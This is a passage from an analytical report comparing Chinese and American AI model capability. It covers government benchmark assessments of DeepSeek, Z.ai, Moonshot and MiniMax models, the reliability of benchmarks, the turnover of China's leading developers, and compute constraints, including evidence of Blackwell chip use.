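The eight-month figure therefore depends partly on how CAISI weights the tests. CAISI gives each field equal weight and divides that weight equally among the field's benchmarks. Because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had one test each while mathematics had three, the three tests on which V4 Pro did badly make up half the total for the nine. If all nine counted equally, those three would make up a third, and V4 Pro would look closer to the leaders. CAISI's weighting is defensible, since the three mathematics tests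 are sets of school contest problems that measure nearly the same skill.

V4 Pro's results give little sign that public benchmarks overstate the ability of Chinese models in particular. CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model that scored slightly below V4 Pro overall. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 per cent and V4 Pro 74. On the private PortBench, which was harder for both, they scored 41 and 44. If DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public test much more than OpenAI had, V4 Pro's score should have fallen more than GPT-5.4 mini's. One pair of models can't settle the matter, though, and OpenAI may have tuned its small model too.

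### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and described its coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that its overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cybersecurity, it matched Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

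The table below compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially released only to selected organisations. The last column shows how many times higher Mythos Preview's odds of success were, a measure that roughly corrects for how easy each test is. These odds ratios are calculated from CAISI's scores and are not CAISI's own figures. They are least exact for ExploitBench and PortBench, which give partial credit.

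| Benchmark | Skill tested | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.2 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Yes | 74.5 | 83.0 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 | 2.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 65.6 | 2.9 |
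| ExploitBench | Exploiting known software flaws | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 80.1 | 5.6 |

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview can't be distinguished by their GPQA Diamond scores, which differ by 1.5 points, less than the margin of error on either score. But on PortBench, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high.

GLM-5.2 may be worse at carrying out a long series of actions with tools, which PortBench and ExploitBench require, than at answering multiple-choice questions like those in GPQA Diamond. Contamination could help explain the contrast between GPQA Diamond, which is public, and PortBench, which is private, but it would not explain why the gap is nearly as wide on ExploitBench, which is also public.

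The same pattern appeared in an earlier evaluation, in which CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking only on public benchmarks. The model scored 89.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8. On Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, it scored 40 per cent against GPT-5's 73.5, so a public benchmark can show a large gap if it is hard enough and tests the right skill.

Comparing SWE-Bench Verified with PortBench is fairer, because both involve programming with tools. Mythos Preview's advantage over GLM-5.2 doubled from an odds ratio of 2.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, to 5.6 on PortBench, which is private, as one would expect if Z.ai had tuned GLM-5.2 to the public test. But Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, also doubled, from 1.3 to 2.6, and its advantage over GPT-5.5 shrank from 2.0 to 1.1. With so few models, differences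 between individual developers could easily look like a difference between countries.

CAISI's results therefore support a modest version of the premise. Popular public benchmarks make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are across a wider range of work, partly because these tests have become too easy to separate strong models. It remains unproven whether contamination adds to the effect, and whether it adds more for Chinese models than for American ones.

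### Kimi K3

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had tied GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking and won at front-end coding. A week later, the two governments' testers published a joint study of K3's cybersecurity skills. None of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks covered those skills, as scaling01 had pointed out.

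*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the most recent American models. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 did not reach the benchmark's most serious milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

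The testers also ran K3 through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later stages take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The gap between K3 and the best American models may therefore be greater than these averages suggest.

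K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times out of ten. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Still, the test showed that a Chinese open-weight model could sometimes complete an attack that only a handful of closed models had completed before. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-defended companies.

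Neither agency converted these scores into months. Scoring "significantly below" the latest models could still mean a fairly short backward lag, because cybersecurity skills had jumped that spring with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model only slightly less capable than those two could have been ahead of anything available in February. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness here.

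### The lag on cybersecurity tasks

UK AISI has made the most careful estimate of the lag in a single field, cyber. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. The comparison is between open-weight and closed models, but the two open-weight models that UK AISI chose as likely leaders, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, are both Chinese.

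The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest, while the hardest need more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper end of the headline range comes from the simulation "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than the range suggests. It fell below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cybersecurity frontier even when it was new. UK AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security knowledge for the next step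 or because it can't sustain a long plan.

If Chinese models trail by four months on short tasks and seven on long ones, benchmarks of short tasks will understate the gap even when nobody has cheated. Long tasks are closer to the work that companies now give to AI agents.

UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would reproduce the big jumps of that spring. Results for Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, suggest that at least one largely has. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares K3.1 Pro, released in October, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old one. UK AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become more capable. The release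 dates imply a backward lag of about four months.

K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of the new networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show that K3.1 Pro did better. Neither model finished UK AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, though UK AISI treats it as representative of the best closed models of June.

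Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had suggested no lag on some tasks. It gives the model 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. Both claims could be true, because they concern different skills. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as the same K3 model with much more post-training, the training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. K3's poor results in July were therefore a bad guide to what Moonshot could do with the same base model three months later.

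### Objections to the tests

An obvious objection to CAISI's findings is that the agency belongs to the government of China's main rival. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the gap between the two countries widens on the agency's chart for V4 Pro but stays roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's findings are useful to American politicians, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the K3 study as evidence that the United States still leads. In its 2025 announcement about DeepSeek, CAISI said that the company's models lagged in cost, security and adoption as well as ability.

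GLM-5.2, the next Chinese model that CAISI assessed, was six months behind instead of eight, which is a reason to be careful about the widening trend. But the charge of bias is less convincing as an objection to the individual scores. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers, including its finding that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also said that the release of Kimi K2 Thinking showed "growing depth" in China's AI sector. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and estimated its lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, while CAISI estimated four. Britain is an American ally, so the agreement isn't fully independent, but CAISI's estimate is at the low end of that range, which is more favourable to China. Chinese official sources also have an interest, and China Daily, which reported a 3 per cent gap, is a state newspaper.

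Tests by people outside either government show that Chinese models can do well on unfamiliar material. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), a study from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, tested 20 models with questions about 495 companies' annual reports. Opus 4.6 came first with 88.4 per cent accuracy, but the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5 came third and fourth. Chinese models refused legitimate questions because of political content filters in only 0.08 per cent of attempts. Answering a question from a supplied passage is a short task, so these results are consistent with Chinese models being weaker at long ones.

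Another objection is that outsiders can't inspect a private test, so they can't check whether PortBench contains errors or favours a style of programming in which American models are strong. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a fuller description, which would help, but it can't publish the questions without spoiling the test. The best available check is to compare the results with those of other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, which a separate foundation runs, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, about the same as its 16-point deficit on PortBench.

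Private test questions are also less protected from American companies than from Chinese ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. But CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, so those questions passed through systems outside its control. There is no evidence that anyone trained on them, but the possibility is worth ruling out because the same test is used repeatedly.

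Hosting can change a model's scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies two main sources of variation: how a tester sets up the benchmark and how they access the model. The set-up includes the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The choice of hosting company caused even wider swings. Open-weight models are especially exposed to this because many companies host them and some do it badly.

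To avoid the problem, CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself, used the settings that their developers recommend, and reproduced the developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it also used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. These checks make a serious hosting error unlikely. The matching scores also suggest that the developers report their GPQA Diamond results honestly.

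However, they don't show that CAISI measured the models' best performance on long tasks. CAISI used the same general-purpose scaffold for every model, and a Chinese model might do better with one designed for it. UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. Results can also differ between runs by the same testers. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report on that model and 24 per cent in the joint study of K3. But even a gain of 15 points, the largest change that The Decoder reports for scaffolds, would leave GLM-5.2 more than 20 points behind Mythos Preview on PortBench.

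When testing ability, the agencies also switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it overstates the gap for ordinary users of cybersecurity tools, who get the American models with those safeguards on. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that UK AISI again disabled Mythos 5's safeguards in the December comparison and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it.

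A more specific weakness of the K3 study is that the agencies calculated the model's overall cybersecurity score from ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all involve exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests the agencies could run. Every other model's score was based on more tasks and a wider range of skills. The agencies acknowledged this and gave K3 a wider margin of error. The ranking is probably right, because "The Last Ones", a very different test, also put K3 between GLM-5.2 and the American leaders. The size of the gap is much less certain, and neither test measures how K3 compares in mathematics, science or ordinary programming.

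## Which developers have led the Chinese field

The lag of the best Chinese model matters for the wide reading of the claim, which covers every Chinese company. The narrow reading applies only to the companies behind China's leaders, so it depends on which companies lead and for how long. In the twelve months to July 2026, the Chinese lead on the ECI changed hands nine times among four companies. In December 2025, a fifth company, MiniMax, matched the best of them on another index.

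### The succession since R1

The table lists every model that had the highest ECI score of any Chinese model when it came out, starting with DeepSeek's R1. It also includes four models that led, or shared the lead, on some other measure. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI's June 2026 list, except for Kimi K3's, which is from September.

| Release | Developer and model | ECI | Where it led |
|---|---|---|---|
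| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 139.7 | ECI |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 (May version) | 142.0 | ECI |
| 25 July 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.0 | ECI |
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | ECI; CAISI's tests |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek, V3.2 | 146.6 | ECI |
| 27 January 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 | ECI; Artificial Analysis |
| 31 March 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.4 | ECI |
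| 7 April 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | ECI |
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | ECI |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 149.7 | CAISI's scale |
| 19 May 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | ECI; Artificial Analysis |
| 16 June 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | Open-weight models only |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 157.3 | ECI; Artificial Analysis |
| 24 October 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | Artificial Analysis |
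| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax, M4 | – | Artificial Analysis (shared) |

DeepSeek led for the first six months after R1's release. Between then and K3's release, no company led for more than three and a half months at a time. Of the 542 days from R1 to K3, DeepSeek led for 243, Alibaba for 169, Moonshot for 117, and Z.ai for 13, in April 2026. It was therefore fair to describe DeepSeek as the one Chinese company worth watching in early 2025, but all except 57 of its days in the lead came in those first six months, and it did not regain the ECI lead between January and September 2026.

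Many of these lead changes rest on score differences too small to trust. On an earlier Epoch AI list, with data through December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, K2 Thinking 145.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 144.6. By those scores, Alibaba would have held the lead from July 2025 until K2.5 arrived, and the lead would have changed seven times instead of nine. It is safer to say that three or four companies were level for most of the year than to name a leader for each month.

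Which model led also depends on the measure. V4 Pro never led on the ECI, because K2.6 had come out four days earlier with a higher score. However, V4 Pro is the latest and highest-scoring model in tomwong001's May 2026 list of successive Chinese leaders, *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*. These are personal notes on a chart, but their figure for V4 Pro, about 800, matches CAISI's. GLM-5.2 scored half a point below Qwen3.7-Max on the ECI. It was the best Chinese model only among those with open weights, since Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7-Max closed.

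The order is different again when users vote. In early August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was fifth in Arena's general ranking and K3 was thirteenth, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Eleven points separated the two on Arena's scale, so users would prefer Qwen's answer about 52 per cent of the time. The ECI, by contrast, had K3 slightly ahead.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and "growing depth"

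Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day in January 2025 that DeepSeek released R1, but almost nobody noticed it. In *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, a comparison of the two companies, 李 (2026) reports that a Moonshot researcher later disclosed that the team had confirmed early on that long written reasoning was promising. The team prioritized long documents because reasoning took too much time and computing, and changed its mind only after OpenAI released o1.

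Moonshot's breakthrough came ten months later with K2 Thinking. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which had been released eleven weeks earlier. K2 Thinking averaged 4.3 percentage points higher across the eight benchmarks CAISI reported. Much of the gain came from CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, where it scored 50.5 per cent to V3.1's 36.7. The two models tied at 40 per cent on Cybench, and K2 Thinking led by 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified.

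CAISI nevertheless saw the release as a sign of "growing depth", because more Chinese companies were now building models at the domestic and open-weight frontiers. A small improvement by a company that had not led before is good evidence that DeepSeek's abilities were no longer rare within China, though it is weak evidence that China was catching up with the United States.

The judgement that K2 Thinking was China's best model is somewhat uncertain, because the table of capability scores included only DeepSeek's models for Chinese comparison, and Alibaba's best models were within about two points of K2 Thinking on the ECI. Moonshot's lead on tests also brought it few users at first. In the month after release, people downloaded K2 Thinking from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, only a tenth as often as R1 in its first month.

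### Kimi K3

K3 was a much bigger step, raising the best Chinese ECI score by four points in a single release, although part of that gain comes from comparing Epoch's June and September lists. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was larger than any recent flagship from rivals such as Z.ai and DeepSeek.

Many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for at least another six months, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value and briefly stopped being the world's most valuable company.

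Lambert writes in Interconnects that Moonshot's K3 and DeepSeek's R1 approached the frontier in different ways. DeepSeek came close in early 2025 by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, while Moonshot got there by skillfully scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments. If Lambert is right, other Chinese companies should find K3's success easier to repeat than R1's, since it didn't depend on spotting a new direction first.

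Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max within days of K3. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) treats the two releases as one event that surprised many in Washington. Chow writes for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, but Epoch's scores support grouping the two models together, with Qwen 3.8 Max less than a point behind K3.

### Since September

DeepSeek may have briefly led again in September. China Daily reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between the two countries fell from about 9 per cent in May to 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. But it also reports that some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot scored higher than DeepSeek's on Artificial Analysis' tests.

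On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder version. 虎嗅's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that tests with unpublished questions or answers now make up 60 per cent of the score, up from 45, and that four complex agent tasks account for 55 per cent. By 8 December models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filled the top ten, led by Fable 5.2 with 65 points. MiniMax's M4 came twelfth with 47, Kimi K3.1 Pro thirteenth, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max fifteenth, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 sixteenth and StepFun's Step 5 seventeenth. In January, on the old version, Kimi K2.5 had ranked fifth, four points behind the leader.

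MiniMax's results show how much a ranking can depend on the test. *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* (2026), an unofficial compilation, gives MiniMax's earlier model M3 a score of 55 on the old index. That placed it second among the Chinese models listed, behind Qwen3.7-Max and ahead of K2.6 and V4 Pro. On the new index M3 scored 19, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). M3 had already ranked well behind the other Chinese leaders on the ECI, so the old index probably overstated its ability.

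M4's score is harder to dismiss because M4 earned it on the harder version. M4 completed 56 per cent of the tasks on the coding-agent test Terminal-Bench 4.1, up from 2 per cent for M3. K3.1 Pro was well ahead with 68 per cent, but M4 beat it by 33 to 25 on a test of changes to whole software projects. The two models therefore have different strengths, despite their tie at 47. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026) calls M4 joint first among open models, but Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists it as proprietary.

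### The argument from depth

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues from this turnover that China has "no single point of failure", because if one or two companies stumble, others keep the country close to the frontier. Gul writes that three companies contest the American frontier, while dozens in China build competitive models and come from unlikely places, including a hedge fund, a university, a phone maker and a food-delivery company. Outsiders are also more likely to be surprised, because they have more companies to watch and less idea which will matter.

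Even if each Chinese company is unlikely to reach the frontier, it may be likely that at least one of them will. Suppose that each of eight companies has a 10 per cent chance of reaching it in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent.

The assumption that the eight companies' chances are independent is weak, because they may all depend on the same scarce chips and learn from the same American models. If so, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where a single shared obstacle decides the outcome for all of them, the chance that any succeeds stays at 10 per cent however many companies there are. Having several strong companies protects China against bad management or a failed training run at one of them, but much less against a shortage that affects them all.

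This protection had a small test in April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4 Pro with an ECI score below that of GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. Moonshot's K2.6 was five to six and a half months behind. If DeepSeek had been China's only serious developer, the country's measured lag would have been at least two months longer.

Some of Gul's evidence concerns video generation and popularity rather than frontier capability. ByteDance's Seedance is among the strongest video generators, but video generation is a different skill from the coding and research that dominate the race for general capability. Gul also notes that Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of all use on OpenRouter within a year, and that Meituan's LongCat-2.0 climbed into the top three, but popularity on a marketplace depends heavily on price. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in early October,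 but two months later it ranked outside the top twenty on Artificial Analysis.

A more basic reply is that American models have held first place on the ECI throughout, so Chinese developers were only ever trading the lead among followers. The frequent changes may even be a sign that these developers share a common ceiling. 李 observes that almost every Chinese company now works on coding, agents and long tasks, and that an ability good enough to be the main feature of a launch can be standard across the industry a few months later. One would expect this pattern if the companies copy well from one another and from the same American leaders.

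Picking each month's winner afterwards also makes every company look stronger than it is. Test scores are partly luck, and the top model has usually had more than its share. Epoch's range for K3 implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. If four companies were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the four scores would on average be about 1.5 points too high, equivalent to five or six weeks of progress at the leaders' pace. The same bias affects the American leaders, so it partly cancels out when analysts compare the two countries, but not when someone credits a single company with the whole Chinese record. That record includes K2.5, released in January, GLM-5.1 in April, Qwen3.7-Max in May and K3 in July, and it is more consistent than any single company's.

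The depth of the Chinese field is a good reason not to dismiss a Chinese company merely because another is ahead this month, but it gives little reason to think that any of them will overtake American developers.

### Three groups of companies

The first group below consists of companies that have had or shared the best Chinese score on a broad measure of capability at some point since January 2025. Companies in the second group have never led, but they have either the resources to do so or recent scores close to the leaders'. Companies in the third group show neither.

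| Group | Developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has led | DeepSeek | Led on the ECI until July 2025 and again that December; two points behind K3 in August 2026 |
| | Moonshot AI | Led on the ECI with four models from November 2025 to July 2026 |
| | Alibaba | Led on the ECI with three models; also has more money than the start-ups |
| | Z.ai | Led briefly in April 2026; had the best open-weight model in June |
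| | MiniMax | Level with Moonshot on Artificial Analysis in December 2026 |
| Could lead | ByteDance | About seven times DeepSeek's computing power; strong video and image models |
| | Tencent | Large resources; Hy4 is widely used but outside Artificial Analysis' top twenty |
| | StepFun | Step 5 came seventeenth on Artificial Analysis, one place behind GLM-5.4 |
| | Xiaomi | Level with K2.6 on the old index in June; outside the top twenty in December |
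| No sign yet | Baidu | Maintains its own models, but none ranks near the Chinese leaders |
| | 01.AI | No recent model among the leaders on any of these measures |
| | Meituan, Ant | LongCat is popular and Ling ranks outside the top twenty; neither has led |

Alibaba has already built a leading model three times, so it does not belong with ByteDance and Tencent as a rich company that could build one if it chose. StepFun ranks higher than its low profile suggests. In December, its Step 5 outranked the tested models from Tencent, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. However, DeepSeek's entry was a Flash model, a label that companies usually give to smaller and cheaper versions, so StepFun has not shown that it is ahead of DeepSeek's best work.

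ByteDance is the hardest developer to place because it has no model in the Epoch or Artificial Analysis rankings used here, though Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University researcher, counts its Doubao among the world's top-tier models. This report puts ByteDance in the second group because of its resources and its work in video and images. 虎嗅 cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control five times as much computing power as ByteDance's research team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. ByteDance would then have at least seven times as much as DeepSeek, which has led the Chinese field with less.

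Absence from a ranking is weaker evidence against some companies than others. Artificial Analysis tests Baidu's models, so Baidu's absence from the top ranks counts against it. But there is little evidence about 01.AI. Even Gul's list of Chinese companies with their own model families, which includes iFlytek, SenseTime and Baichuan, omits it.

A company should join the first group when one of its models gets the best Chinese score on a broad index that includes unpublished questions, preferably with support from a second source. MiniMax's M4 has the top score but not yet the second source, so MiniMax's place is provisional. A company should leave the group if it goes a year without a model within seven ECI points (about six months of progress) of the Chinese leader. A poor independent test result for ByteDance's best model would affect the company's placement more than another good video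 generator would.

Any such grouping goes out of date quickly. In September 2026, MiniMax's best ECI score was nearly ten points below that of Moonshot's K3, so anyone choosing companies from that list would reasonably have left MiniMax out. Three months later, MiniMax had caught up with Moonshot.

### The same standard for American companies

The United States also has companies outside the top three that spend heavily and trail the frontier, notably xAI and Meta. If trailing by several months makes a Chinese company insignificant, it should make xAI and Meta insignificant too. All five companies in the next table released a major model in April 2026. The scores are from Epoch AI's June list, and the lags are calculated the same way as the earlier ones.

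| Developer and model | Release in April 2026 | ECI | Backward lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 3.9 to 4.6 months |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.4 | 5.0 to 6.4 months |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.7 | 4.6 to 6.0 months |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.7 | 8.5 to 12.3 months |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 8.3 to 12.0 months |

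Meta was a little ahead of the best Chinese companies that month, and xAI was level with DeepSeek and behind the other two. These scores don't justify including xAI while excluding Moonshot. The comparison looks similar in December. The top three companies filled the first ten places on Artificial Analysis and M4 came twelfth, so at most one model from any other company, including xAI and Meta, can have ranked above M4.

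Meta does better in Arena's user votes. In mid-November its Muse Wonder was fourth in the general ranking and the best Chinese model, K3, was 22nd, according to IT之家's weekly summary. The gap was only 23 points, however, which means users would choose Muse Wonder's answer over K3's about 53 per cent of the time. The same ranking put K3 above the newer K3.1 Pro, which illustrates that voters reward things other than capability.

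There are two better arguments for treating the American companies differently. First, xAI has reached the frontier, which no Chinese company has done. Grok 4, released in July 2025, tied with OpenAI's o3 at the top of the ECI until GPT-5 overtook both a month later. Second, xAI and Meta can buy as many of the best chips as they can afford. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that xAI used about fifty times as much computing to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, though the Grok 4 estimate is speculative.

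But the records of Meta and xAI also show that a developer's resources don't reliably predict how well its models will perform. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored almost seven points below DeepSeek's R1, although Meta was far richer than DeepSeek. A year later Meta's Muse Spark was ahead of every Chinese model then available. xAI went from being tied for first place to being more than eight months behind in under a year. Similarly, ByteDance and Tencent have enough money to reach the front of the Chinese field, but that doesn't guarantee they will.

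## Limits set by chips and by reliance on American models

Premise 2 of the case against Chinese developers is that they will stay behind because they have too few chips and depend on learning from American models. A shortage of chips slows a developer's own research, while losing access to American models removes a shortcut.

### What developers use compute for

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only part of a developer's compute. Developers also train many smaller models to find out which ideas work, and they need chips to serve users for as long as the model is in use.

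The final run is the easiest of these to protect, because a developer knows roughly how big it will be and can postpone other work while it lasts. Will DePue, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), estimates that five recent Chinese models each needed about 500 to 3,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in most cases for two to three months. DePue calculates the number of operations in a training run as about six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), then divides this by the speed of the chips, assuming that they achieve 35 per cent of their maximum. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048. Buying the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million,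 which DeepSeek could easily pay out of the billions it raised in 2026.

A chip shortage does more harm to experiments. Researchers who have to wait to run an experiment learn from it later, and those who run a smaller one instead can get the wrong answer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of four at 10²⁵. A developer with only enough chips for the smaller test might abandon the design. Davidson is writing about AI speeding up its own development, not about China, but the point applies to any developer short of chips.

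A developer with too few chips for serving its models must accept fewer paying users, slower answers or tighter limits on use. Publishing a model's weights helps because other companies can then serve it, but those companies also collect much of the revenue. A strong new model is therefore poor evidence that its developer has enough chips to serve it.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

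The United States bans the sale of Blackwell chips to China, but The Information reported in December 2025 that smugglers had got some to DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers installed the chips in data centres in other countries, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that an American official later told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, and that the company would probably remove technical traces of them before releasing its model. Neither report included technical evidence.

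DePue found such evidence in the published weights of six models: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, MiniMax's M3 and Ant's Ling-3.1-flash. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The arrangement of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced these traces.

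With so many combinations, some will match by chance. DePue calculates that the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma, or eight standard deviations above random variation. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. K3 and K3.1 Pro share a seed, which fits Moonshot's statement that they are the same base model, so the six models probably came from five training runs.

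The traces show which kind of chip created the starting numbers. Training the model on the same hardware would be natural, but DePue acknowledges that the traces don't prove this. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, though DePue has ruled them out for V4-Flash and thinks them very unlikely for the rest. The traces also don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and The Information reported that chips abroad were decisive for K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

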